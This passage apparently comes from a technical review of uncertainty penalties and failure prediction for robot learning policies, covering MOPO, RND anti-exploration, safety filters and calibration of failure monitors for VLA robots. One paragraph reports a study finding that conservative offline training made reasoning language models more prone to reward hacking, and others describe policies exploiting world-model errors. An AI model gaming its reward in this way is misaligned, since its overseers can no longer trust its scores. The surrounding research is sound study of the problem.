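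cautious collision probability = L(mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f)

The collision cost is proportional to this probability times the square of the speed. Suppose λ is 1 and the mean of f is −3. The cautious probability is about 8% if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 50% if it is 3. To keep the collision cost the same in the second case, the robot has to reduce its speed by a factor of about 2.6.

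A planner could also become safer simply because any penalty discourages speed. To check this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. On a simulated drone with one obstacle, constants of up to 10 didn't make training safer. A constant of 100 made it safer, but the drone flew far from its target speed. Penalising uncertainty gave a much better trade-off between safety and speed, so the benefit came from penalising particular situations. With the uncertainty penalty, a real drone had fewer collisions but took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, though the researchers ran each setting only twice.

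*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) extended the idea to moving obstacles, such as pedestrians. Because slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway, its planner penalises uncertainty at any speed. For each of 11 headings, the planner computes a weighted sum of the time to the goal and the mean and variance of the predicted collision probability. Headings towards an unfamiliar obstacle have a higher variance, so the robot passes it with a wider margin.

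They trained the planner in simulation with accurate observations and then introduced faults:

| Observations of the obstacle | Uncertainty | Collisions, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Added noise | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Speed hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| One in five missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

In another test, obstacles no longer cooperated to avoid collisions as they had during training, but uncertainty did not rise noticeably. A penalty on uncertainty gives no protection in such a case. Lütjens and colleagues suggest either that the new obstacles looked familiar, because cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when far away, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty.

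### Penalising a whole plan

If the planner has a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, it can penalise unfamiliarity at every step of a plan. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, use an ensemble of such models:

1. Sample many sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each sequence several times, using one randomly chosen model throughout each simulation.
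3. Score the sequence by its predicted reward minus β times the variance of the predicted states.
4. Sample new sequences close to the best ones and repeat.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then plan again.

Predictions spread out as they reach further ahead, so the method divides each variance by its usual value for that number of steps. This keeps distant predictions from dominating the penalty.

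The researchers tested the penalty on a cart that balances a pole, after deleting all training data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The penalty reduced the time the pole spent in that range, but also the reward. Deleting the data made this side unfamiliar but no more dangerous than the other, so the experiment shows only that the penalty keeps a system near its data.

### Low reward and catastrophic states

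*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, which trains an ensemble of models in varied practice environments, such as simulations with cars of different widths, and then adapts to a new one. The ensemble predicts a range of outcomes for each plan, and this range is wider when the models are uncertain. CARL's two versions guard against different outcomes in that range, rather than penalising disagreement itself.

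The low-reward version averages only the worst half of the predicted rewards. Suppose the predictions for a tight turn are 12, 12, 4 and 4, and those for a wide turn are 7, 7, 6 and 6. The tight turn has the higher mean (8 versus 6.5), but its worst half averages 4, compared with 6 for the wide turn, so the cautious planner chooses the wide turn.

The catastrophic-state version scores a plan A by

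R(A) − λ · g(A)

where R(A) is the mean predicted reward. To get g(A), it takes the share of models that predict a catastrophe at each step with more than a set probability, and adds up these shares over the plan. This version needs practice data in which somebody has labelled the catastrophic states. It can rule out driving over a kerb even when every model predicts that the shortcut will earn a high reward, whereas the low-reward version cannot.

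The catastrophic-state version generally did better. On a running robot with a disabled joint, it earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for a planner without caution and 750 for the low-reward version. In a driving task with a car twice as wide as any in training, it was the only method to complete the turn. In a task where a robot hand had to rotate two balls, the catastrophic-state version dropped them less often than the planner without caution at all six ball sizes, while the low-reward version dropped them more often. With the longest poles in a balancing task, however, almost every method failed in almost every episode.

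Knowing which states were catastrophic was therefore worth more than general pessimism in these tests.

General pessimism can work well if one action has a known, acceptable result. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble to predict rewards for naming handwritten digits. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent single pictures of clothing. An agent that optimised for the worst of 20 sampled reward models asked for help 89% of the time, compared with about 2% for one that used a single model. On familiar digits, the pessimistic agent asked 2% of the time. It was never told that asking was safe, but for the clothing, the models' predicted rewards were similar for asking and varied for every other action.

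### MOPO and the lower bound on reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, without any new trials. One approach fits a dynamics model to the dataset and trains the policy on simulated rollouts. The model will be wrong in places, and training favours actions whose results the model overestimates. These errors go uncorrected because no new data is collected.

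Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

penalised reward(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s. With the right λ and u, the penalised return in simulation is a lower bound on the policy's true return, meaning its total reward with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The argument has four steps:

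1. Let V(s) be the true return from state s onwards. At each step, the model's error matters only through G, the average V over the next states it predicts minus the average V over the real next states.
2. Adding up γG over a simulated rollout, with the usual discounting, gives exactly the expected difference between the simulated and the true return.
3. The size of G is at most c · d, where d is the distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states, and c reflects how much V can vary.
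4. If u is at least d for every state and action, a penalty of γc · u removes at least as much as the error can add.

Setting λ = γc therefore gives

true return ≥ penalised simulated return

for every policy, so training that raises the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the penalty falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the total u along that other policy's simulated path. It should therefore do about as well as the policy that collected the data, because u should be small there.

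Suppose a robot chooses once between two actions, and λ is 2:

| Action | Predicted return | u | Penalised return | Possible true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 to 11 |
| Unfamiliar | 14 | 3 | 8 | 8 to 20 |

The penalty makes training favour the familiar action, which is sure to return at least 9, over the unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar action would really have returned 16, avoiding it loses between 5 and 7. But if the estimate of u for that action is 1 when it should be 3, its penalised return is 12, and training favours it although its true return may be only 8.

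The guarantee therefore depends on u bounding the model's error everywhere, including where there are no data to check it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate they use in practice has no such guarantee. It is the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state. This is that member's estimate of noise and does not measure disagreement among members. Kahn and colleagues had already warned that a network trained to output a variance may not output a high variance for unfamiliar inputs.

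The theoretical λ can also be very large. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the future return can be as high as 100. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability of the next state, the penalty is then 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues instead treat λ as a setting to tune, but tuning usually means trying policies out, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

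D4RL is a standard benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. On 11 of the 12 D4RL datasets tested, MOPO beat the same method without a penalty or other changes for offline use. The exception was a hopping-robot dataset that included expert runs. MOPO scored 23.7 on it, compared with 56.0 for the unpenalised method and 111.9 for behavioural cloning.

MOPO can still enter states outside its data when the predicted gain is large enough. Trained on recordings of a robot running, it learned to jump while running and achieved a return of 4,017, whereas the best recorded run would have scored 1,809 under the same reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied this approach to real robots, measuring uncertainty by the variance between ensemble members.

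### Random network distillation as a penalty

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses the same novelty score as a bonus when an agent can explore and as a penalty when it must learn offline.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use the RND error as the penalty b, without a dynamics model. Subtracting b from the recorded rewards would change little, because it is close to zero for recorded actions. They subtract it where the policy proposes an action of its own, in the target for learning the value function Q:

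target = r + γ · average of [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the policy's action there.

Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded in 2022 that RND could not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough for this purpose. Nikulin and colleagues found that RND could separate them about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks, but that policies trained with it still did badly. To find out why, they trained policies only to minimise the RND penalty. The penalty stayed far above its level on the recorded actions, and some policies moved further from those actions. Although the penalty was higher for unfamiliar actions, following its gradient did not lead policies back to familiar ones.

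They solved this by changing how the frozen random network combines its inputs, so that the state rescales and shifts features computed from the action. The resulting RND method averaged 85.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, the same as EDAC, an ensemble method with up to 50 networks. The same learning algorithm without a penalty averaged 16.2. On harder maze tasks, the RND method averaged 76.6 and the best ensemble 83.6.

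A score that works well in a monitor may fail as a penalty. A monitor only needs the score to be higher in unfamiliar states, but a penalty also needs a slope that training can follow toward familiar states.

### Latent safety filters

A safety filter leaves the task policy alone until its next action would make a failure unavoidable, and then substitutes a safer one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build theirs on a world model, which encodes camera images as an embedding z and predicts how actions change it. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled failures, is negative when the robot has failed. Leaving out discounting, the filter's value function is

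V(z) = min( ℓ(z), maximum over actions of V(next z) )

V is the robot's smallest future distance from failure if it acts from now on to keep that distance as large as possible. If the task policy's action would lead to a state where V is below a small threshold, a fallback policy trained to maximise V takes over.

The filter learns entirely from predicted futures, which may be wrong. In one example, a world model's training data never showed a car entering a dangerous area. When the researchers simulated the car driving in, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the area as harmless.

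Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure too. It replaces ℓ(z) with

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where u is an ensemble's disagreement about the next embedding, κ is a positive constant, and ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration. The score has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state, because an impossible jump can end in a perfectly familiar state. In a simulated driving test, a density score for the state alone led the filter to recognise 56% of unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%, and UNISafe reached 95%.

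They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one, with 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
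| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, with variance as the score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Avoiding known failures and avoiding unfamiliar states reduced failures by similar amounts, and doing both reduced them more than either alone. Two offline methods that lowered the value of unfamiliar actions, but didn't use a separate set of unfamiliar failures, still failed 33% and 41% of the time.

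Using the variance of the ensemble's mean predictions as the score led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe's usual score, but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the variance score, although Depeweg and colleagues class the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty. Another possible reason is that UNISafe's usual score, a divergence, measures disagreement relative to the noise each model predicts, so it gives less weight to differences in steps that are hard to predict.

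UNISafe does not guarantee safety. It assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state, and its conformal bound covers only false alarms on familiar transitions. If even the fallback action would lead somewhere unfamiliar, Seo and colleagues recommend stopping and asking for help.

### The cost of too much caution

A penalty for uncertainty can prevent an agent from discovering that an unfamiliar option is better. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The dataset contains only plays of the first machine, which has a 50% chance of paying 1. An ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as high for the second machine, so a large enough penalty makes the agent play the first one forever.

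An agent that plays only the first machine earns 50 on average over 100 plays. Another agent tries the second machine ten times and then stays with the better one. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, this agent earns about 90. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46, only 4 less than if it had never tried the second machine. The argument for trying it depends on mistakes doing little harm. If each losing play were a car crash, ten trials would be unacceptable.

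Ni and colleagues' full method, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over an ensemble of plausible world models, with no penalty. The policy has a memory of the rollout so far and can adapt to it. On 33 datasets, NEUBAY was about as good as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor.

NEUBAY still measures unfamiliarity, but uses it to decide when to end a simulated rollout. It often simulates 64 to 512 steps, while most methods simulate only a few. Long rollouts help because they give less weight to the estimated value of the last state, which tends to be too high without a penalty. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256.

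Caution can also interfere with learning by trial and error. In a difficult training case, Lütjens and colleagues found that 80% of runs ended in a collision with a constant penalty on uncertainty. They obtained a better policy by rewarding uncertainty at first and gradually turning the reward into a penalty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that penalties may restrict exploration when an offline policy continues to learn online. Its method trains several policies with different degrees of caution and chooses between them based on the state.

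The right penalty weight, λ, is hard to find in advance. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, so a λ that is mild in one task may be prohibitive in another. It uses conformal calibration to put the scores on a common scale. Calibration cannot fix a score that ranks states wrongly. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalty methods perform and generalise badly.

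Some unfamiliar places are safe. In one driving test, Seo and colleagues had to switch off their penalty for unfamiliar states outside the mapped area, because leaving that area was a good way to avoid the obstacle. They could do this only because the simulator gave them the car's true position.

### Optimising against the score

A planner is much more likely than a monitor to run into a score's mistakes, because it searches for plans that look good. Suppose a score is wrongly low for 1% of dangerous plans. A monitor checking one dangerous plan has a 1% chance of missing it. Kahn and colleagues' drone planner compared 190 plans at each step. If all 190 were dangerous and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one had a wrongly low score would be about 85%. If the dynamics model also overrated that plan's reward, the planner would probably choose it. Training a policy involves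 the same kind of search, but a much longer one.

World models for VLAs have made this a practical problem. *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model predicting a successful grasp for actions that fail on the real robot. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), warns that reinforcement learning on such inaccurate rollouts rewards a policy for exploiting the model's systematic errors instead of making progress on the task.

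*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trains a policy on imagined videos, with a vision-language model judging whether each shows success. To find unreliable videos, it regenerates each one from different random noise and lowers the reward if the verdicts differ. This should catch errors that vary with the noise. But if the world model makes the same mistake every time, the verdicts agree and the false success keeps its full reward.

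*HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to detect unreliable rollouts and gives them less weight, which improved results on LIBERO. This model learns from hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other errors, which the policy could then drift towards.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that conservative offline training made reasoning language models more prone to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward score, when they continued to learn online. Its experiments used one ensemble of three reward models for both the reward and the measure of uncertainty. With this design, an error that all three models share can produce both a high reward and low uncertainty.

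A more direct remedy is to correct the model in the states the policy now visits, as DAgger does with an expert's labels. *WoVR* repeatedly refines its world model as the policy changes, so that the model stays accurate for the policy's current actions. A purely offline learner has no new data for such corrections, so the policy can keep exploiting any error that the uncertainty score misses throughout training.

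## How well unfamiliarity scores predict actual failure

A designer who has to weigh the disruption of a stop against the damage of a crash needs to know how likely a failure is. The AUROC doesn't measure this. It depends only on how the scores rank the rollouts, so it can be perfect even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a predictor that gives every rollout the average failure rate is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the rollouts that fail from those that succeed.

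### Ranking and calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. To calculate it, researchers group rollouts with similar predictions, find the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share of successes, then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower values are better for both.

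Suppose eight of ten rollouts succeed. One predictor gives every rollout an 80% chance of success. Another gives 95% to seven rollouts, all of which succeed, and 50% to the other three, of which one succeeds.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% or 50% | 0.085 | 0.077 | 0.94 |

The constant predictor has no calibration error, but its predictions can't be used to choose which rollouts to watch. The second predictor has a better Brier score because the score measures both calibration and how well the predictions separate likely successes from likely failures. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split the score into two parts. The first is the squared calibration error. The second is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the success rate among rollouts with the same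 prediction, and it is small when the predictions sort rollouts into groups with nearly certain outcomes. The two parts are 0 and 0.16 for the constant predictor, and about 0.01 and 0.067 for the second predictor.

Platt scaling converts an unfamiliarity score u into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(αu − β))

The designer fits α and β to rollouts with known outcomes. With α = 2 and β = 3, a score of 0.5 becomes an 88% probability of success and a score of 2 becomes 27%. If α is positive, a higher score always means a lower probability of success, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Platt scaling can therefore correct the scale of a score, but cannot make it better at telling failures from successes. Fitting it also requires some failures, and one of the main attractions of unfamiliarity scores is that they don't need any.

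### VLAConf's probabilities

VLAConf applies Platt scaling to its Coin-Flip score. Its premise is that a policy succeeds more often in states that the demonstrations cover better. Huang, Gu and colleagues argue that this follows from imitation learning, since the policy learned to reproduce the demonstrations. If the gripper always closes next to the object in the demonstrations, a gripper that closes far from it is in a poorly covered state and will probably lift nothing.

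The evaluation used 500 rollouts of π0.5 on each of three LIBERO suites, which are groups of ten tasks. In each suite, 50 rollouts were used for calibration and 450 for testing. The policy succeeded about nine times in ten, so each calibration set had only about five failures. VLAConf's score for each rollout was the highest value reached by the halfway point.

The comparison included a constant prediction equal to the success rate in the calibration rollouts and a logistic regression trained on the policy's embeddings and the same labelled outcomes. It also included DeepSVDD, which trains a network to map successful demonstrations close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as its score.

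| Method | ECE | Brier score | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant prediction had the lowest calibration error because the success rate was similar in the calibration and test rollouts. VLAConf had the highest calibration error of the four, but it was by far the best at ranking failures above successes.

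VLAConf's advantage appeared only once the robot was moving. With just the first observation, its Brier score in the main comparison was 0.082. Always predicting each suite's success rate would have scored about 0.079 on those rollouts, so the first observation added nothing measurable. By halfway through the rollout, VLAConf's score had improved to 0.067.

Nearly all of this improvement depended on giving the network the step number. Without it, the Brier score fell only from 0.090 to 0.088. The pattern was clearer with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that failed more often. The score fell from 0.161 to 0.107 with the step number, but only from 0.169 to 0.166 without it.

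Huang, Gu and colleagues conclude that evidence from a rollout has to be interpreted relative to progress in the task. But their definition of a rollout's halfway point allows a simpler explanation of the results. For a successful rollout, the halfway point is half the time the robot took to succeed. If it is half the time limit for a failed one, a success at step 120 is scored at step 60, and a failure with a 300-step limit is scored at step 150. A network that receives the step number could then tell the two apart without using any information about the scene. The researchers acknowledge that these results are retrospective, since a running robot does not know when it will finish.

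They also tested using the score to decide when to call in an expert policy for up to four chunks of actions. On 300 rollouts of one suite, π0.5 succeeded 88.7% of the time without help. Using VLAConf to call the expert on 10% of rollouts raised success to 94.7%. DeepSVDD reached 93.0% with the same amount of help. Calling the expert at a fixed time, on 9% of rollouts, reached 91.0%.

With more help, the order reversed. The fixed-time rule reached 94.0% with help on 27% of rollouts, while VLAConf reached 92.0% with help on 30%. These differences could be due to chance, but the fixed-time rule is clearly a strong baseline. Rollouts ended at success, so any robot still working at a late step was more likely than average to fail.

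### How much a clock can predict

In many evaluations, a successful rollout stops when the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so an alarm that goes off at a fixed late step can detect most failures. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *EgoOddball* by replacing a monitor's score with the number of steps elapsed. They applied the same calibration and alarm rules to this step count as to FIPER, the monitor that combines unfamiliar observations with action entropy.

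| Task | FIPER, whole rollouts | Clock, whole rollouts | FIPER, equal running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | – |

(The figures are balanced accuracies.)

The last column includes only rollouts still running after a quarter of the longest rollout's duration, and counts only alarms up to that point. The clock scores exactly 0.5 there, because all the rollouts have been running for the same time. FIPER stayed above chance on some tasks, but by much less than it did over whole rollouts.

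Li, Fan and colleagues confirmed the cause in 816 new episodes with GR00T N1.7, another VLA. When every episode ran for the same number of steps, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Ending episodes at success raised it to 0.965. The researchers also calculated that a perfectly chosen time limit would reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.76 on 21 of 25 published sets of rollouts.

Elapsed time is a legitimate clue to failure, and an operator can use it too, but an alarm based on it usually comes late. On a measure that gives more credit for early detection, elapsed time was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks.

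Differences in rollout length can also inflate the AUROC. In an experiment with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that successful rollouts took a median of 13 decisions and failed ones 28. The number of decisions alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. A score based on perturbing the network's activations also reached 1.000 over whole rollouts, but only 0.539 over the first five decisions. The AUROC of a check on whether successive plans agreed fell from 1.000 to 0.629. The policy failed only about 2% of the time, so the five-decision figures are imprecise, and five decisions may be too few for a problem to develop.

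Unfamiliarity scores still carry some information about failure after the effect of time is removed. In an exploratory analysis of GR00T, Li, Fan and colleagues compared only rollouts of the same task that were still running at the same step. A score based on the distance between images had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.76, depending on the step. However, much of this information may also be available from the robot's movements. In a later test with 1,248 new episodes, adding image novelty to a predictor that already used the robot's state and actions raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, less than the 0.02 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest useful gain. The actions already depend on the images the policy received, so this result does not measure the total value of vision.

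A detector with a high AUROC may also warn too late. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared the timing of alarms with when a language model judged that each failure had begun. In one test on new tasks, a detector trained on failures raised its alarms late by an average of 27% of the rollout's length. The paper attributes this to a training loss that favours higher scores at later steps. Some other failures may be undetectable until the end. *SAFE* (2025) describes rollouts that looked plausible to human annotators until time ran out.

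### Counting demonstrations instead

Keller and colleagues avoided the effect of elapsed time by calculating scores before the robot moved. They tested SmolVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks. The initial training data included demonstrations of only three of these tasks, plus 30 other tasks. The researchers then added randomly chosen demonstrations in ten rounds. Before the first round and after the tenth, they ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting states per task.

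They tested whether tasks with higher average scores have lower success rates, and whether starting states with higher scores fail more often within a task. The first column below gives a rank correlation for the comparison across tasks, where 1 would mean that the scores put the tasks in exactly the right order. It averages the results before the first round and after the tenth. The second column gives the AUROC within tasks after the tenth round.

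| Score | Rank correlation across tasks | Failure AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, input part of the policy | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Kernel variance, action part of the policy | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Velocity-field disagreement (two policies) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Generative uncertainty (two policies) | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Across tasks, the number of demonstrations for each task predicted failure at least as well as every uncertainty score. That number is the same for every start within a task, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by definition.

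Before the first round, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the three tasks it had demonstrations for, and almost always failed on the other seven. Any score that separated these two groups of tasks would predict failure well. Even the entropy of a single policy's actions had a rank correlation of 0.72 at that stage. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, its correlation fell to 0.15.

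Detecting that a task is missing from the training data is still useful, because a deployed robot may encounter tasks and scenes for which nobody has counted the training examples. But a rank correlation of 0.75 across tasks is little help in predicting whether the next attempt at a familiar task will fail.

Within a task, failure is hard to predict partly because outcomes depend on chance. After the tenth round, differences between tasks accounted for 27% to 37% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between starts of the same task accounted for 20% to 25%. The remaining 44% came from differences between repeated runs of the same start. A score calculated from the first observation cannot predict these differences, because that observation is the same in every run.

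Chance also limits how high the AUROC can be. Suppose half the starts of a task fail 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. A score that gave the exact risk of every start would have an AUROC of only 0.70, because many runs from low-risk starts would fail and many from high-risk starts would succeed. An AUROC of 0.61 is therefore closer to the best achievable than it looks, although the limit for these tasks is unknown.

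To estimate how informative a trial run would be, Keller and colleagues compared ways of ranking each task's starts by how much a stronger policy would gain from taking them over. They scored each ranking on a scale where a random order gets 0 and the best order in hindsight gets 1. A ranking based on one earlier run of each policy scored 0.27 when checked against two further runs. The kernel variance from the action part scored 0.11 and velocity-field disagreement 0.07. Within a task, the kernel score from the input part and velocity-field disagreement had a rank correlation of only about 0.26. These two scores mostly selected different starts, and the outcomes were too noisy to show which selection was better.

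### Changes that matter and changes that don't

The standard starting states of a LIBERO task differ little. To test the scores on larger differences, Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and then altered the inputs, for example by darkening the scene, rewording the instruction or blacking out the wrist camera. Across the original and altered starts together, the within-task AUROC for predicting failure was 0.79 for kernel variance from the action part, 0.76 for kernel variance from the input part, and 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement.

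The scores can therefore rank starts within a task when a visible change affects the outcome. Changes that were easier to detect also tended to do more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 between how well a score detected a change and how much success the policy lost. This figure depends on which changes the researchers chose, and including more conspicuous but harmless ones would have lowered it.

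The exceptions were large. Some changes that the action-part score detected almost perfectly lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made it fail every time. Some changes to the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 points, although the score detected them only moderately well. Mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera with no observed drop in success. As Keller and colleagues point out, the kernel variance is calculated without using outcomes, so it cannot show whether the policy copes with an unusual input.

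Even a correct warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. The researchers trained a second policy with altered inputs and measured what it would gain by taking over:

| Condition | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 79% |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 50% |

A handover would help greatly in the last three cases. When the workspace camera had moved, both policies' performance dropped similarly, so a handover would achieve little. When something partly hid the target object, the second policy did 9 points worse than the first.

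### Why the two studies seem to disagree

VLAConf's AUROC of 0.876 is far above the 0.54 to 0.61 that Keller and colleagues found within tasks. The main reason is probably that a dropped object or a missed grasp may already be visible halfway through a rollout, while the first image can show only that the starting conditions are unusual. Before the robot moved, VLAConf's probabilities were no better than a constant either, so the two studies agree where they are most comparable.

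Elapsed time may explain part of the rest. DeepSVDD also used observations from the first half of the rollout, but it did not condition on the step as VLAConf does. Its AUROC of 0.571 is within the range that Keller and colleagues found.

Another difference is that VLAConf's AUROC compares failures and successes from all ten tasks in a suite. If some tasks are much harder than others, a score can get a high AUROC by tracking which task the robot is doing. Li, Fan and colleagues found that a predictor given only the task's identity had an AUROC of 0.843 on a published set of LIBERO rollouts.

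Recognising the task was probably less important for VLAConf. In the experiment with expert help, a rule based on each task's past success rate raised success only from 88.7% to 89.7% when 10% of rollouts received help. Huang, Gu and colleagues do not report a comparison of rollouts of the same task at the same step, which would show how much VLAConf learns from the scene itself.

### Brief spikes in long rollouts

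A monitor can also lose a useful signal when it combines scores from many steps. Suppose a successful rollout has a steady uncertainty of 0.5 for 300 steps. A failed rollout of the same length has an uncertainty of 1 for 60 steps around a missed grasp and 0.3 for the rest. The failed rollout has the lower mean, 0.44, even though it contains the only serious warning.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, tested OpenVLA, which chooses each part of an action from 256 possible values. They measured the entropy of these choices and averaged it over each rollout. On the ten long LIBERO tasks, this average predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

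Taking the single highest entropy value did even worse, because successful rollouts also have brief spikes when the robot makes fine adjustments. Tang and colleagues therefore averaged the entropy over a sliding window and took the highest average. With windows of 70 steps, or about 3.5 seconds, the AUROC rose to 0.699. It reached 0.738 when they gave extra weight to moments when the robot's movements changed direction, and 0.838 when they also tuned the weight of each part of the action. They tuned these weights on rollouts with known outcomes, and the gripper received one of the highest.

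Some of the improvement may come from the length of the rollouts. A longer rollout contains more windows, so its highest window score tends to be higher even if the robot is doing nothing unusual. The mean does not have this bias. Comparing the highest score so far among rollouts still running at the same step would remove it.

### Learning from the next prediction

An operator needs a probability that changes sensibly as the rollout proceeds. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define a sequential Brier score, which compares the prediction at each step with the final outcome. The best prediction under this score is the probability of success given everything observed so far. This probability is the policy's value function when success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. It also equals one minus the risk, to the extent that the observations reveal the state.

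The usual way to train a failure predictor is to label every step of a rollout with the final outcome. Suppose a robot reaches a state from which it succeeds 80% of the time, but this time it drops the object. Every step before the drop is then labeled "failure", although nothing had gone wrong yet. With enough rollouts these errors average out, but failed rollouts are often scarce.

Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise by using the next prediction as the target. If f is the predictor, hₜ is the history up to step t and y is the outcome, training minimises

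Σ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where the sum runs over all steps before the last step T. Only the last prediction has to match the outcome directly. The prediction just before the drop moves towards the low values that follow it, but in other rollouts the same state leads to high values, and the predictor settles between them.

The researchers tested this with a recurrent network that used a policy's internal features and learned from both successes and failures. The table compares the network's Brier scores under the two kinds of training, on tasks in its training data and on new tasks.

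| Policy and setting | Known tasks: usual training | Known tasks: temporal-difference | New tasks: usual training | New tasks: temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.220 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 0.215 |

Temporal-difference training gave better probabilities in seven of the eight comparisons. The real-arm results are especially useful because all rollouts of a task had the same length, so a predictor could not infer the outcome from duration. Half the Franka rollouts failed, so a constant prediction of 50% would score 0.25. On new tasks, the usual training scored worse than that and temporal-difference training scored better.

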